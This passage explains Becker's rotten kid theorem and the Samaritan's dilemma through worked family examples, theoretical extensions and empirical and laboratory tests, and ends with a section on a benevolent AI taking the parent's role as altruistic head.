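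Both would be better off if the family spent 80 on the house, leaving Jane with 22 and Tom with 18. But if Jane contributed only 80, the parent would give them 20 each, and Jane prefers to spend 90 on the house.

The theorem does hold if the kids have identical preferences and the parent treats them alike. In the example with logarithms, it is enough that b is the same for both kids, but then their preferences also satisfy Bergstrom's condition once we choose suitable units for utility. Chiappori and Werning found other families that don't satisfy Bergstrom's condition, in which the parent's favouritism exactly offsets a difference in tastes. For example, one kid might care twice as much about the house while the parent gives his utility half as much weight, and the theorem would fail with any other weights.

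This objection refutes the exact claim, but the loss need not be large. If b is 2 for Tom and 2.1 for Jane, Jane brings the total to about 81.3, whereas the parent would have chosen 80.7. Tom contributes nothing, but the parent evens out their remaining money.

Dijkstra explains how Cornes and Silva could find an exception to a condition that Bergstrom had called necessary. Bergstrom's condition is necessary for the theorem to hold for every way the kids' actions might affect the family budget, but Cornes and Silva considered only budgets that depend on the total contribution. Dijkstra argues that theirs is the only exception of this kind, and that it doesn't carry over to his more general model.

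### When an extra dollar matters less to someone who has more

In Bergstrom's formula, another dollar is worth A(a) to every kid, rich or poor. But many parents give more to a poorer child because they think the money will help him more. Gugl and Leroux (2015), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility*, extend the theorem to cover this case. They also meant the extension to apply to governments, since a federal government may believe the same spending does more good in a poor region than in a rich one.

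Utility is almost transferable if there are increasing functions gᵢ, one for each family member and the same for all actions, such that every frontier has the form

Σgᵢ(uᵢ) = λ(a)

where λ(a) is a number that depends on the actions. Suppose Tom and Jane each have a wellbeing equal to the square root of their money. The squares of their wellbeings add up to family income, so each frontier is a quarter circle and richer families have larger ones. Tom and Jane would make the same choices if we measured their wellbeing in money. But the measure matters to a mother who cares how happy they are, because each further gain in Tom's happiness costs her more than the last.

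Gugl and Leroux assume, as Bergstrom did, that the head treats each kid's utility as a normal good. They also assume that she treats the kids' utilities as Hicksian substitutes, so if one kid's utility became more expensive and she received just enough extra money to meet her aims as well as before, she would buy more utility for each of the others. Under these assumptions, they conclude that the kids behave well if and only if utility is almost transferable.

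The extra assumption matters because frontiers can now be curved. As the family gets richer and the head makes Jane happier, each further increase in her wellbeing requires giving up more of Tom's. If the head responded by cutting back on Tom's wellbeing too, Tom might lose from the family's gain. A head who treats the two kids' wellbeing as substitutes shifts toward Tom instead. A head satisfies both requirements if his objective is a sum of increasing, strictly concave functions of each kid's utility, meaning that each function flattens out as utility rises.

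The mother who maximized √u₁ + √u₂ is such a head, yet Tom gained by quarrelling with Jane. The children's utilities fail the test if family income can vary enough. Suppose another action would leave the family with an income of 80 and no quarrels. Its utility frontier, u₁ + u₂ = 80, would cross the frontier u₁ + 2u₂ = 90, which almost transferable utility rules out.

If the only possible frontiers are the original two, however, the functions

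g₁ = −ln(110 − u₁) and g₂ = ln(10 + u₂)

add up to 0 everywhere on the first and −ln 2 everywhere on the second. Utility is then almost transferable by the letter of the definition, and Tom still profits from the quarrels.

Gugl and Leroux's proof uses convex functions, which never flatten out, but g₂ flattens out as Jane's wellbeing rises. They infer convexity from the shape of the frontiers, but Tom and Jane's frontiers have the required shape and still allow this g₂. Convexity therefore has to be a separate assumption. Adding it excludes the quarrels, because two convex functions could fit the first frontier only if both were straight lines with the same slope, and such lines would not fit the second.

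## Two periods: spending early to be helped later

The proof for a family that wants only money assumes that the family spends its income once. In most families, a child can spend his money this year and ask his mother for help next year. He can therefore profit from her generosity even if he has no work to avoid and no sister to quarrel with.

In *The Rotten-Kid Theorem Meets the Samaritan's Dilemma*, Bruce and Waldman (1990) extended Becker's model to two periods to study this problem. In the first period, the selfish child takes an action that affects the whole family's income and chooses how much to save. The parent can give him money in either or both periods.

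According to Lagerlöf's summary, if the parent still wants to give something in the second period, the child chooses the action that maximizes family income, as Becker claimed, but saves too little, because the parent will give him more if he has less. Bruce and Waldman concluded that "rotten kids actually act rotten in at least one dimension".

The parent can also give early. Rebelein (2002), in *Ricardian Equivalence Survives Strategic Behavior*, explains that a larger gift in the first period leaves the parent less able to give in the second. If the early gift is large enough, the parent gives nothing later, and the child stops overspending because he has no further gift to expect. But the parent then can't use a later gift to influence his other behaviour.

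### Sixty now and sixty later

Suppose that Tom is an only child with 60 this year and no income next year. His mother has set aside 60 to live on next year, and money earns no interest. Tom's utility is

ln(what he spends this year) + ln(what he spends next year)

and his mother's aim is ln(what she spends next year) plus Tom's utility. They have 120 between them, and her first best is to divide it into three equal amounts. Tom would spend 40 this year and save 20. She would then give him 20, so that each of them could spend 40 next year.

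If she decides on the gift next year, she will divide whatever is left equally. Tom knows this, so he chooses his savings, s, to maximize

ln(60 − s) + ln((60 + s)/2)

His mother's gift falls by half a unit for every unit he saves, which Lagerlöf compares to a tax on saving. He does best by saving nothing. He spends 60 this year and receives 30 from his mother next year, and she keeps 30. He is as well off as if he had 42.4 to spend in each year, compared with 40 in the first best.

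The outcome is inefficient. If Tom saved 17.6 and his mother gave him 24.9, he could spend 42.4 in each year and be just as well off, while she would have about 35.1 instead of 30.

The figures are the same as the lazy son's because the algebra is the same, with early spending in place of free time and savings in place of earnings. Tom also tilts the frontier in his own favour, as the quarrelsome brother did, because spending early makes his mother's help more valuable to him. If we measure his wellbeing as the product of his spending in the two years, another unit of spending next year adds 60 when he has spent 60 this year, but only 40 when he has spent 40.

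Rebelein points out that a kid who does this is acting rationally if he knows that his parent won't let him suffer, even though he may look shortsighted.

Tom still has no reason to make the family poorer. Suppose he could take 6 this year at a cost of 12 to his mother's savings. The family would have 114, of which he would spend 57 this year and receive a quarter, 28.5, next year. Both amounts are smaller than before, so he would not take the 6. The income reading of the theorem therefore holds in this family, since Tom does nothing to reduce the 120, but the first-best reading fails because he spends too much of it too soon.

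### What an early gift can do

Tom's mother could give him 20 this year. If she couldn't add to it later, he would spend 40 in each year, which is her first best. But if she can add to it, he will spend 60 of his 80 this year and save 20. She will then give him another 10, so the early gift changes nothing.

A slightly larger gift works without any promise. If she gives him 25, he has 85. He could spend 60 this year and, with her help, have 30 next year, but he does slightly better by spending 42.5 in each year. She keeps 35, which is less than the 42.5 he has for next year, so she doesn't want to give him any more. The smallest early gift that works is about 24.9. It brings the family to the efficient outcome that leaves Tom no worse off than overspending.

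The early gift becomes dangerous if Tom can also take 6 at a cost of 12 to his mother.

| Early gift | Tom this year, Tom next year, mother next year | The same amounts if Tom can take 6 at a cost of 12 to her |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60, 30, 30 | 60, 30, 30 (he refrains) |
| 20 | 60, 30, 30 | 43, 43, 28 (he takes it) |
| 25 | 42.5, 42.5, 35 | 45.5, 45.5, 23 (he takes it) |

Once Tom has received 25, he loses nothing by taking the 6, because he no longer expects a later gift. A gift of 20 is also too much, since the extra 6 lets him manage without her later help. No early gift solves both problems, because Tom refrains from taking the 6 only if the gift is less than about 19 and stops overspending only if it is at least 24.9.

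The damage he can do determines which problem his mother should accept. In this family, she does better by waiting and letting him overspend. If he could gain only 1 by making her lose 2, she would do better to give him 25 early and accept the loss. He would then spend 43 in each year, and she would still have 33. Dijkstra describes this conflict between giving first and giving last.

Lagerlöf proves that the recipient saves too little only if the giver's altruism is neither too weak nor too strong. A kid with a stingy parent expects no help and saves for himself. If his parent is extremely generous, the gift may be so large that he wouldn't want to save even if its size didn't depend on his savings.

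### When both people save

So far, Tom's mother has had no saving decision to make, and Tom has cared only about himself. In *Altruism and Time Consistency*, Lindbeck and Weibull (1988) consider two agents with overlapping concerns, who may care about each other's welfare. They could be two relatives, a social bureau and its client, or two units of an organization. One agent can free ride by presenting the other with a fait accompli, such as an empty bank account.

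Lindbeck and Weibull connect this with what the economist János Kornai called a soft budget constraint. A division of a company may overspend its budget because it expects head office to cover the shortfall. This can happen even if head office doesn't care about the division's welfare, as long as head office would lose something by letting the division fail.

Mutual affection reduces the problem but may not remove it. If Tom gave his mother's spending half as much weight as his own, he would save 12 instead of nothing. He would spend 48 this year, and each of them would spend 36 next year after she gave him 24. Both would be better off still if he saved one more unit and she gave him the same 24. But he wouldn't save it, because he would expect her to give less if he did.

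If the mother also chooses how much to save, the outcome can depend on what each expects the other to do. Lindbeck and Weibull found that some families have more than one equilibrium when both people choose at the same time. For example, suppose Tom has 100 this year and his mother has 80. Each wants to spend in both years, and she gives his utility as much weight as her own.

In one equilibrium, Tom expects no help. He spends 50 in each year, his mother spends 40 in each year, and she gives him nothing. In the other, he spends 72 this year and saves 28. She expects this and saves 44, so next year she can give him 8, which leaves each of them with 36 to spend. Tom prefers the second equilibrium, and his mother prefers the first. The 4 extra units she saves to help him are enough to make overspending worthwhile. If he expected her to save only 40, he would provide for himself.

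The parent may gain by choosing her savings before the kid chooses his. Rebelein compares several orders of moves in a numerical example where the parent starts with 12 and pays 2 of it in tax, while the kid starts with 8. Both save at a positive interest rate, and the parent gives to the kid in the second period. Rebelein chose the numbers arbitrarily but says other values gave similar comparisons.

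| Order of decisions | Kid spends early, late | Parent spends early, late | Gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent commits to the gift beforehand | 4.84, 4.84 | 5.75, 5.75 | 0.33 |
| Parent saves first | 5.65, 4.36 | 5.68, 5.17 | 1.00 |
| Both save at the same time | 5.82, 4.49 | 5.32, 5.32 | 1.37 |
| Kid saves first | 6.60, 4.20 | 4.98, 4.98 | 2.20 |

When the parent saves first, she spends more in the first period than she would if they chose together, so the kid has less to extract from her later. The gift falls from 1.37 to 1.00. She is slightly better off, even though she has distorted her spending. The kid does best when he saves first, because the parent then has to adjust both her saving and her gift to what he has left.

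A person who saves too little can still help an economy that has too much saving overall. Lagerlöf describes a 1993 model by O'Connell and Zeldes in which children are altruistic toward their parents. If the parents ignored how their savings affected the help they received, the economy would accumulate so much capital that everyone could gain if people saved less. But the parents save less to get more help, which reduces the capital stock and raises the interest rate. The economy then becomes efficient in this respect.

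### Tom and Jane compete for help

A second child can make overspending more tempting. In *Governmental Transfers Can Reduce a Moral Hazard Problem*, Glazer and Kondo (2010) study families in which two selfish recipients depend on the same donor. Each recipient knows that if he is the poorer of the two, the donor will shift money from the other to him.

Suppose Tom and Jane each have 60 units this year, while their mother has 60 for next year and values each child's utility as much as her own. She divides whatever is left next year into three equal parts. If Tom saves one more unit, she cuts his gift by two thirds of a unit and gives half of that to Jane. An only child would lose just half a unit. Neither Tom nor Jane saves, so each spends 60 this year and 20 next year, when their mother also has 20.

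Glazer and Kondo's remedy is a tax on the donor that pays for fixed transfers to the recipients. Suppose the government announces that it will take 30 from the mother next year and pay 15 to each child. Each child then saves 22.5 this year and spends 37.5 in each year, and the mother keeps 30. All three are better off than before. Each child has more to spend next year than the mother does, so she does not want to give them more.

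The tax helps because it leaves the mother less to give and stops her from taking Jane's share to rescue Tom. She might therefore vote for it, even though she could give the same amounts herself. But the transfers have to be large enough. If the government paid only 5 to each child, their mother would reduce her own gifts from 20 to 15, and they would go on overspending.

This solution assumes that the government will keep to its plan when the mother would not. A government that cared about poor people could face the same problem, because it might want to give more to someone who had spent everything. Lindbeck and Weibull illustrate this with the example of a social bureau and its client.

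### Compulsory saving, gifts in kind and insurance

A government could instead force the recipient to save. If the law required Tom, as an only child, to save 20 of his 60, his mother would give him 20 and the family would reach her first best. Lindbeck and Weibull suggest that compulsory social security could reduce free riding in this way. But Tom would be worse off than when he overspent, unless he also received a larger gift.

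Forcing Tom to save also doesn't determine what he invests in. Bruce and Waldman (1991), in *Transfers in Kind*, considered another remedy, giving help in a form that the recipient cannot spend as he likes. A VoxEU column explains the problem with one of their examples. If people can receive benefits for as long as they are poor, they have less reason to invest in anything that would raise their incomes, since they bear the cost themselves.

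In Lagerlöf's summary of the argument, the government helps the same person twice. The recipient would use an early cash payment inefficiently because he expects more help later. Everyone can therefore gain if the government ties the first payment to something useful, such as an investment he cannot quickly turn into cash. Lagerlöf adds that Becker and Murphy made this argument about families in 1988, though without a formal model.

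The following example shows why cash may not be enough. Tom now has only 30 this year, while his mother has set aside 90. He could take a course that costs 20 this year and raises his pay by 28 next year.

| What the mother does this year | Does Tom take the course? | Tom this year, Tom next year, mother next year |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 10 in cash | No | 40, 40, 40 |
| Gives 30 in cash | No | 60, 30, 30 |
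| Pays for the course and gives 10 in cash | Yes | 40, 44, 44 |

If she gives him 30 in the hope that he will use 20 of it for the course, he spends it all on himself. He would bear the whole cost of the course this year but keep only half of the extra pay, since his mother would reduce next year's gift. If she pays the college directly, he cannot spend that money on himself. Both then have 4 more next year than if she had only given him 10 in cash.

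This is a reason to give someone schooling or training even if he knows what is good for him. Tom understands that the course is worth more than it costs, but he turns it down because his mother would share the benefit and not the cost.

People can also rely on others' generosity by not insuring themselves. Coate (1995), in *Altruism, the Samaritan's Dilemma, and Government Transfer Policy*, studies poor people who might suffer a loss and rich people who would help them if they did. The poor dislike risk, but they may go without insurance because they expect private charity to help them. Coate shows that the government can avoid the resulting inefficiency by giving the poor insurance instead of unconditional transfers.

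Suppose Tom has 60, his mother has 50, and there is a one in ten chance that he will lose 50 in a fire. Full insurance costs 5, his average loss. He would buy it if nobody were going to help him. But if he were uninsured, a fire would leave him with 10, and his mother would give him 20 so that each had 30. If he bought the policy, he would have 55 and she would give him nothing, because he would have more than she did. With logarithmic utility, he prefers to go uninsured and rely on her.

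If she gave him 5 in cash to pay for insurance, he would keep the money, and after a fire she would have to give him another 15. If she buys the policy for him, he always has 60 and she always has 45. They both prefer this to leaving him uninsured. She pays 5 every year instead of 20 in one year out of ten, so she pays more on average, but neither has to live on 30 after a fire.

Tom's mother can pay for his course or his insurance policy directly, but she has no similar way to make him save. If she puts money in an account that he can't touch until next year, he may spend more of what he already has.

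### Whether governments can shift money between generations

Bruce and Waldman also considered what their two-period model of the family implied for public debt. Becker had taken from Barro the claim, known as Ricardian equivalence, that it makes no real difference whether a government taxes people now or borrows and taxes them later.

Rebelein shows that replacing taxes with debt need not have real effects, even when a selfish child overspends to manipulate an altruistic parent. He quotes a survey by John Seater, which argued that the switch must have real effects because it changes what parents and children can threaten each other with.

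Suppose that Tom's mother has 70 before tax, and the government taxes her 10, leaving her with 60. If it instead borrows the 10 and taxes Tom 10 next year, she keeps all 70. Tom still spends 60 this year, and next year she gives him 40 instead of 30. After he pays the tax, each of them has 30, just as before. Tom overspends in either case, but the debt doesn't make him richer or poorer.

The change in taxes doesn't affect Tom's spending because he expects his mother to divide whatever the family has left next year, and that total stays the same. Rebelein proves that the same allocation remains an equilibrium whether the parent saves first, the kid saves first or both save at the same time, as long as the parent's gift is positive before and after the change. In the numerical example in his table, moving the tax from the parent to the kid raises the gift by 2.86, which is the kid's tax plus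 interest, and changes nobody's spending.

A large transfer in the other direction can have real effects. Suppose the government takes money from Tom's mother this year and gives it to him. If it moves 20, she reduces her own gift by 20 and nothing else changes. But if it moves 25, Tom stops overspending and she stops giving. He spends 42.5 in each year and she has 35, so the policy makes both of them better off.

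Bruce and Waldman's model has the same turning point. Rebelein argues that neutrality fails there because private gifts have stopped, not because the child behaves strategically. He is right about the immediate cause, since a family in which no one manipulates anyone also has a turning point. If Tom's mother had committed to a total gift of 20, the government could change the family's consumption by transferring more than 20.

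But Tom's behaviour determines where the turning point is and what happens when the family reaches it. When his mother gives late, the government has to move almost 25 before it has any effect, and Tom then abruptly switches from saving only what the government gave him to providing for himself. Ricardian equivalence could therefore hold perfectly in tests with small policy changes and still fail for a large one.

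Different assumptions about gifts can also produce a range of incomes in which nobody gives anything. Rebelein describes a model by Laurence Kotlikoff, Assaf Razin and Robert Rosenthal (1990) in which two people care about each other, and either can refuse a gift that seems too small. If a public transfer moves them into or out of the range where nobody gives, changes in their gifts don't fully cancel its effect.

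### Moves and schooling

Bargaining power, like money, can connect one period with the next. Couples without a head may bargain over their income, and a decision they make this year can change how well each partner can bargain next year. Shelly Lundberg and Robert Pollak studied this problem for two-earner couples deciding where to live.

Suppose a husband and wife have 100 together and would have 40 each if they separated. If each gets what he or she would have alone plus half the gain from staying together, they have 50 each. Moving to another city would raise their joint income to 120, but he would then have 70 on his own and she would have 30. By the same rule, he would get 80 and she 40. She refuses to move, although the couple would be 20 richer.

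He could offer her 55 to come with him, and both would gain if she could rely on the offer. But once they had moved, he could bargain again from his stronger position, and she would have no way to hold him to his promise. Lundberg and Pollak conclude that binding commitments would remove the inefficiency but that spouses can seldom make them. They think the same problem could affect decisions about education, having children and going out to work.

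In Becker's money-only family, the move would cause no difficulty if one spouse were a rich enough altruist and made the transfers afterwards. Lundberg and Pollak's couple has no such altruist, so a choice that benefits the family overall can leave one spouse worse off.

A family can also make poor long-term decisions even when it has a head in every period. In a three-generation version of Becker's game, middle-aged adults care for their elderly parents and pay for their children's education, and the old may leave a bequest. The rotten kids later become altruistic parents themselves.

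Within a single period, Becker's mechanism works for care, and the middle-aged follow an efficient rule in choosing how much to provide. But they spend too much on education, plausibly for the same reason as Tom. Spending on their own children makes them poorer, so an elderly parent who cares about them may leave them a larger inheritance. Over the long run, the model's families provide too little care as well as too much education, even though they follow the efficient rule for care in each period.

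## What families and experiments show

The rotten kid theorem has consequences that researchers can check in real families. If a kid loses a dollar of income and the head gains one, the head should give the kid a dollar more. The family should also produce as much as it can, and a selfish kid should turn down private gains that would cause the others larger losses.

The theorem itself is the claim about selfish kids, and it assumes that the head makes one-for-one transfers. A family could be efficient even without a head, for example because its members bargain well. Economists have used surveys to test the claims about transfers and efficiency, and laboratory experiments to test the claim about selfish kids.

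### What parents do when incomes change

*Parental Altruism and Inter Vivos Transfers* (Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff, 1997) estimates how much more parents would give a child if one dollar of income moved from the child to them. It uses the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American survey that covers parents and their adult children. An altruistic parent would give back the whole dollar. Among parents who were already giving, the estimated increase was less than 13 cents.

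The estimate combines two responses, because nobody actually shifted income between parent and child. Parents gave about 5 cents more for each extra dollar of their own income and about 8 cents less for each extra dollar the child earned.

The parents' small response to their own income is consistent with altruism, since a head may care only a little about her kid. Suppose Tom's mother wants him to have 5% of whatever the two of them have together. If she earns another dollar, she gives him 5 cents more. If he earns another dollar, the family is richer by the same amount, so she still wants him to be only 5 cents better off and cuts his gift by 95 cents. The two responses add up to a dollar however she wants to divide the money. Parents who give 5 cents more when they earn another dollar should therefore give 95 cents less when the child does, but the estimated cut is 8 cents.

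Transfers that respond so weakly would hardly restrain a selfish kid. In the family with 150 to share equally, Tom's mother would cut his gift by 8 if he took 6 at a cost of 12 to her. If she instead cut it by 8 cents for each dollar he gained and 5 cents for each dollar she lost, the gift would shrink by only 1.08 and he would come out almost 5 ahead.

Corner solutions, where parents give nothing, can't explain this result because the test covers parents who were already giving. They may still matter for other families, since only about a fifth of the children received anything in a given year, and some of the others may have had parents who would have liked to take money from them.

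An altruistic parent might also make up for a lost dollar later, perhaps in her will. Altonji and colleagues dealt with this by including uncertainty and limits on borrowing in their model. A child who cannot borrow needs help while his income is low, so his parent has a reason to give it then. The model also allows some families to be more altruistic than others.

McGarry, in *Testing Parental Altruism*, showed that even then an altruist may not give back the full dollar, because she also uses a child's current income to predict his future income. Suppose Tom earns 20 this year and expects to earn 20 next year, while his mother has 100 for both years. She wants each of them to spend the same amount each year, which comes to 35, so she gives him 15 this year. Suppose 4 of this year's income then moves from Tom to her. If she thinks his loss is temporary, she gives him 19. If she thinks he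 will earn only 16 next year as well, she expects the family to have 136 in total instead of 140. Each of them can then spend 34 a year, so she gives him 18, which is only 3 more than before, although she is just as altruistic.

McGarry's argument weakens the test, but it would explain only part of the shortfall in this family. If Tom and his mother both had many years left and she expected his loss to be permanent, she would still raise this year's gift by about 2, or 50 cents for each dollar moved. She would raise it by less if Tom had many more years left than she did.

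A related objection is that one year's income is a poor measure of how well off someone is. A medical student may earn less than a shop assistant yet need less help in the long run. Altonji and Villanueva therefore estimated how much of an extra dollar of lifetime resources parents pass on to their children, and found that they give 2 or 3 cents in bequests and about 2 cents in gifts while they are alive. Measuring parents' income better therefore doesn't seem to reveal a much larger response. These figures don't show how parents respond to a child's lifetime income, which is where the earlier estimate of 8 cents fell so far short.

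Parents may also give money in exchange for visits, as in the theory of strategic bequests. A child who earns more may want more money for each visit, so the amount he receives need not fall as his income rises. This could explain why parents' gifts respond only weakly to a child's income, but it treats the gifts as payment, whereas Becker assumed they were altruistic.

Glazer and Kondo cite a 1995 finding by McGarry and Robert Schoeni that parents give more financial help to children with low incomes than to those with high incomes. This is the direction Becker predicted, but the theorem requires more than that.

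### Husbands' and wives' plots in Burkina Faso

Spouses deal with each other for years and can usually see what the other does, so one might expect them to avoid obvious waste. *Gender, Agricultural Production, and the Theory of the Household* (Udry, 1996) tested this on farms in Burkina Faso, where husbands and wives cultivate separate plots and have considerable control over their own harvests.

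The data came from a survey of 150 households in six villages. Interviewers visited about every ten days during the growing seasons of 1981 to 1983 and recorded the labour, manure and harvest on more than 4,600 plots. Udry compared plots that members of the same household had planted with the same crop in the same year, and adjusted for plot size, soil and location.

Women's plots yielded less than men's, and the gap was more than 30% of the average yield. Women's plots received much less labour from men and less from children, and virtually all the manure went to plots that men controlled. Each extra load of manure adds less to the harvest than the one before, so a household could have grown more by moving some of it to the women's plots. Udry estimated that these households could have grown about 6% more of the crops concerned by making better use of the labour and manure they already had.

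On the characteristics that the survey recorded, women's plots were as good as men's or better, so recorded differences in land quality don't explain the gap. The gap also remained on plots within 100 metres of home, so it wasn't due to long walks to distant fields. Udry found no significant evidence that men and women used different farming techniques, but he could not rule out unrecorded differences in the soil. He found no gap in the Sahel, the poorest of the three regions.

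Yields differed among men as well as between men and women. Household heads got higher yields than the other men in their households, most of whom were their sons. The difference was about 18% of the average yield.

This is a test of efficiency, and Udry didn't establish that the husbands were altruists who shared out money after the harvest. If they were, something else must have kept the theorem from holding. Many families may have been at a corner, where the husband gives his wife no money. Suppose a husband could move a load of manure from his own plot, where it adds 5 to the harvest, to his wife's plot, where it would add 12. If he were already giving her money, he could move the manure, cut his gift by 8 and leave both better off. If he were giving her nothing, he would have no gift to cut and would lose 5 by moving the manure, unless he could rely on her to repay him. Average income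 in the survey was below $100 a person, so many husbands may have had little to give.

Udry suggests that when a wife receives plots at marriage, her husband commits to providing her with a certain income. The couple would harvest more if he farmed some of her land and paid her for it, but they had no financial asset that could give her an equally secure income. The commitment that protects her therefore also prevents them from combining their land and manure more productively.

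Households still allocated labour and manure more efficiently than villages did. Udry estimated that sharing them between households would have raised a village's output by 13%, about twice the gain from sharing them better within households.

Later research has qualified the result without overturning it. Kazianga and Wahhaj (2015) ran the same kind of test on nuclear and extended families and rejected efficiency for both. In the nuclear families, however, plots farmed by one member yielded nearly as much as those the family farmed together. Nikiema and Bitibale (2024), in *Gender Gap in Agricultural Productivity and Differences in Crop Choice*, still describe the causes of the gap between men's and women's farming productivity as unresolved.

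Udry cites studies of what Canadian and Taiwanese families bought, in which researchers could not reject efficiency. They did reject the view of the family as a single consumer, because purchases depended on which member had received the income, contrary to Becker's model of the family head.

### Gifts and working hours in the Philippines

If kids like free time, they may respond to help by working less, as Tom did. Sescon, in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*, looked for this in 40,551 observations from 2003 Philippine household surveys. He compared weekly hours worked per household member with the share of household income from gifts and remittances, adjusting for income per person and the kinds of jobs members had.

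| Weekly hours per household member | Observations | Change in hours if the share of gifts is 10 percentage points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 24 | 5,914 | 22 minutes less |
| 24 to 40 | 11,958 | 16 minutes less |
| Between 40 and 56 | 12,169 | 4 minutes less |
| 56 or more | 10,362 | 30 minutes more |

Sescon interprets the reductions as signs of the Samaritan's dilemma. He calls the people who work the longest hours "altruist" workers. Among them, more help is associated with more effort, but the survey does not directly measure their motives.

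The differences are small, and they don't show that anyone was exploiting a giver. Sescon acknowledges that some people may have worked less because they received gifts, while others may have received gifts because they worked less. An altruist who helps relatives when they can't find enough work would produce the same pattern, even if none of the relatives were lazy. Grouping people by their working hours and then trying to explain those hours can also distort the estimates.

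The surveys contain no information about the givers, so Sescon couldn't check whether they were altruists, whether they gave last or how they responded to changes in effort. He also had to leave out family members who had no work, which would have excluded Tom, who stopped working altogether.

### Families in the laboratory

In *Free-Riding and the Provision of Public Goods in the Family*, Peters, Ünür and colleagues (2004) tested whether children would give up a private gain for their families. Parents and children played a public-goods game both with their own relatives and with strangers.

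In a typical game of this kind, four players have 10 tokens each and can keep them or put them into a shared account. The experimenter doubles whatever is in the account and divides it equally among the players. Each token a player contributes gives the group two tokens but returns only half a token to him, so a selfish player among strangers keeps everything. In the family Becker describes, a selfish child would contribute everything, because he would expect his parents to share out the larger total at home.

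Parents and children both contributed more when they played with relatives, which suggests that they cared about one another. But the children contributed less than would have maximized family income. In a 1997 version of the study, they also gave less than their parents did, and their contributions generally fell as the game went on.

This is evidence against the theorem as a description of children's behaviour, but weaker evidence against Becker's reasoning, because a child has no selfish reason to contribute unless he expects his parents to adjust his pocket money or other gifts afterwards.

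Ehmke, Schroeter and colleagues (2012), in *Relating Behavioral Elements of Household Food Negotiation to Childhood Overweight and Obesity*, reached a similar conclusion using a different game. They recruited 50 mothers in Laramie, Wyoming, each with a child aged eight to ten. In each of four rounds, the mother received 25 tokens worth 5 cents each and had to give her child at least five. The child could then pay one token to add four to the mother's total or subtract four from it.

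A child who rewarded his mother raised their combined total by three tokens, while a child who punished her lowered it by five. Of the 50 children, only eight ever rewarded their mothers and six never changed their mothers' totals, so at least 36 used the option only to punish. Punishment seems to have worked, because mothers whose children had punished them were significantly more generous in the next round in two of the three cases where this was possible.

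Ehmke and colleagues concluded that the data don't support the theorem. But each mother had to give first, and the child moved last in every round. This put the mother in King Lear's position, which the theorem doesn't cover. The children also had to spend their tokens on snacks while the mothers received cash, so mothers and children were not dividing a single good. The children's punishments are more like the lambs' blackmail.

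*Incentive Effects of Parents' Transfers to Children* (Ünür, Peters and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which the parent acted last. The participants were parents and teenagers recruited around Ithaca, New York, and two thirds of the parents had a college degree. In each period, two siblings received random incomes, and their parent then divided $1 between them. Later in the experiment, one of the siblings could first make a bet that would lose money on average. The parent saw the siblings' incomes but couldn't always tell whether a low one came from a bad bet or bad luck.

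A parent who evens out incomes can make such a bet attractive. Suppose Tom has $3, Jane has $2 and their mother has $1 to divide. If Tom doesn't bet, she gives the dollar to Jane and they have $3 each. But suppose that before she divides it, Tom can take a bet with an equal chance of winning 80 cents or losing $1. If he wins, he has $3.80 and the dollar still goes to Jane. If he loses, both children have $2 and their mother gives them 50 cents each, so he has $2.50. He ends up with $3.15 on average, so he gains from a bet that loses the family 10 cents on average. He gains because his mother shares his losses but is at a corner when he wins, meaning that she gives him nothing and can't take any of his winnings.

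If she always gave each child 50 cents, Tom would have $3.50 without the bet and $3.40 on average with it, so he would have no reason to take it. The parents in the experiment moved toward this policy. They compensated the poorer child when incomes depended only on luck, but generally became less willing to do so once one child could bet.

The teenagers were more likely to take unfair bets when their parents couldn't detect them. This is hard to reconcile with Becker's theorem, in which the parent doesn't need to know what a child has done. The teenagers may have expected their parents to care about bad behaviour as well as its results, as the parent in Netzer and Schmutzler's model does. But the bets that parents couldn't detect came up when the teenagers' own income was low, so their attitude to risk may also explain the result.

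Ünür and colleagues also asked some of the families whether they had shared the winnings after going home, and 95.8% of the parents said they had not. If the families in the earlier public-goods game behaved the same way, a selfish child had good reason to keep his tokens.

### A simulated husband and wife

Da Silva (2024), in *Reevaluating the Rotten Kid Theorem*, studied the couple with the night light using a computer simulation and online AI tools instead of real couples, a method he calls an "online in silico experiment". The simulation gave both partners various cognitive biases and tracked the husband's contributions and each partner's utility over 1,000 iterations. The husband's contributions fell on average, and the effects on the couple's wellbeing were unpredictable.

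Da Silva concludes that selfish people with cognitive biases may not always act in the family's interest. His simulation can show what follows if people have the biases he assumed, but only observations of real couples could show whether they do. The night light example also makes it hard to separate the effects of bias from the other reasons the theorem fails, because Bergstrom had already shown that a rational wife might accept the electrician's offer.

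## A benevolent AI in the place of the head

The head in Becker's theorem can be someone other than a parent. Dijkstra treats a government that maximizes social welfare as the altruist and its citizens as the selfish agents. The theorem then bears on how a government can set incentives so that people who pursue their own interests also maximize social welfare. Like a parent, the government has to choose whether to help people before or after they act.

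An AI system could be in the head's position if it cared about people and controlled something they wanted, such as money, services or its own working time. No published work seems to apply the rotten kid theorem to AI by name, so this application is inferred from the economics. The nearest match is a post called *alignment as equilibrium design*, which applies Becker's separate theory that criminals respond rationally to incentives. It covers how incentives and correction could make AI systems behave well, whereas the rotten kid theorem concerns how people would behave toward an AI that already meant well.

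### Enough to give, and the last word

Suppose Tom and Jane are now strangers who depend on the same AI. If the AI can only hand out money from a fund, it is at a corner with anyone who already has more than it would want them to have, and gives them nothing. In a large population, that could be most people. An AI that set taxes as well as benefits could avoid the problem because it could also take money from them.

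But a large population weakens the incentive even then. Suppose that the AI evens out incomes among 1,000 people with 50 each, and that Tom can make 6 at a cost of 12 to Jane. If he does, the total falls from 50,000 to 49,994 and everyone ends up with 49.994. The theorem still holds, but Tom loses only 0.006, compared with 2 in the family of three. He would come out ahead if he could hide just 0.01 of income from the AI, whereas in the family he would have to hide more than 3. An AI that looked after a whole society would therefore need far more accurate accounts than a parent does.

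The AI's own help can raise the opposite problem, because there may be plenty of it. A mother who spends more on Jane has less for Tom, but a program that explains algebra to Jane can explain it to Tom at the same time. If Tom ruins her notes, the AI can spend longer with her without spending less with him, so he has no reason to leave the notes alone. The theorem holds only if the AI has something for everyone and has to give Tom less when Jane needs more.

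An AI might find it easier than a parent to keep a promise, since its designers could give it a rule that it cannot revise. Tom's mother could not get him to work by giving him 20 in advance, because he knew she would add to it. An AI that could not give him more than 20 would not have this problem.

The AI's owner might still have the last word. If Tom expects the owner to change the rule or otherwise help him when he is in need, he will stay in bed. The same is true if he can turn to a second AI that helps anyone who is short of money. Even an AI with a rule that nobody can change doesn't have the last word if people can harm each other after its final payment.

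### Knowing how well off people are

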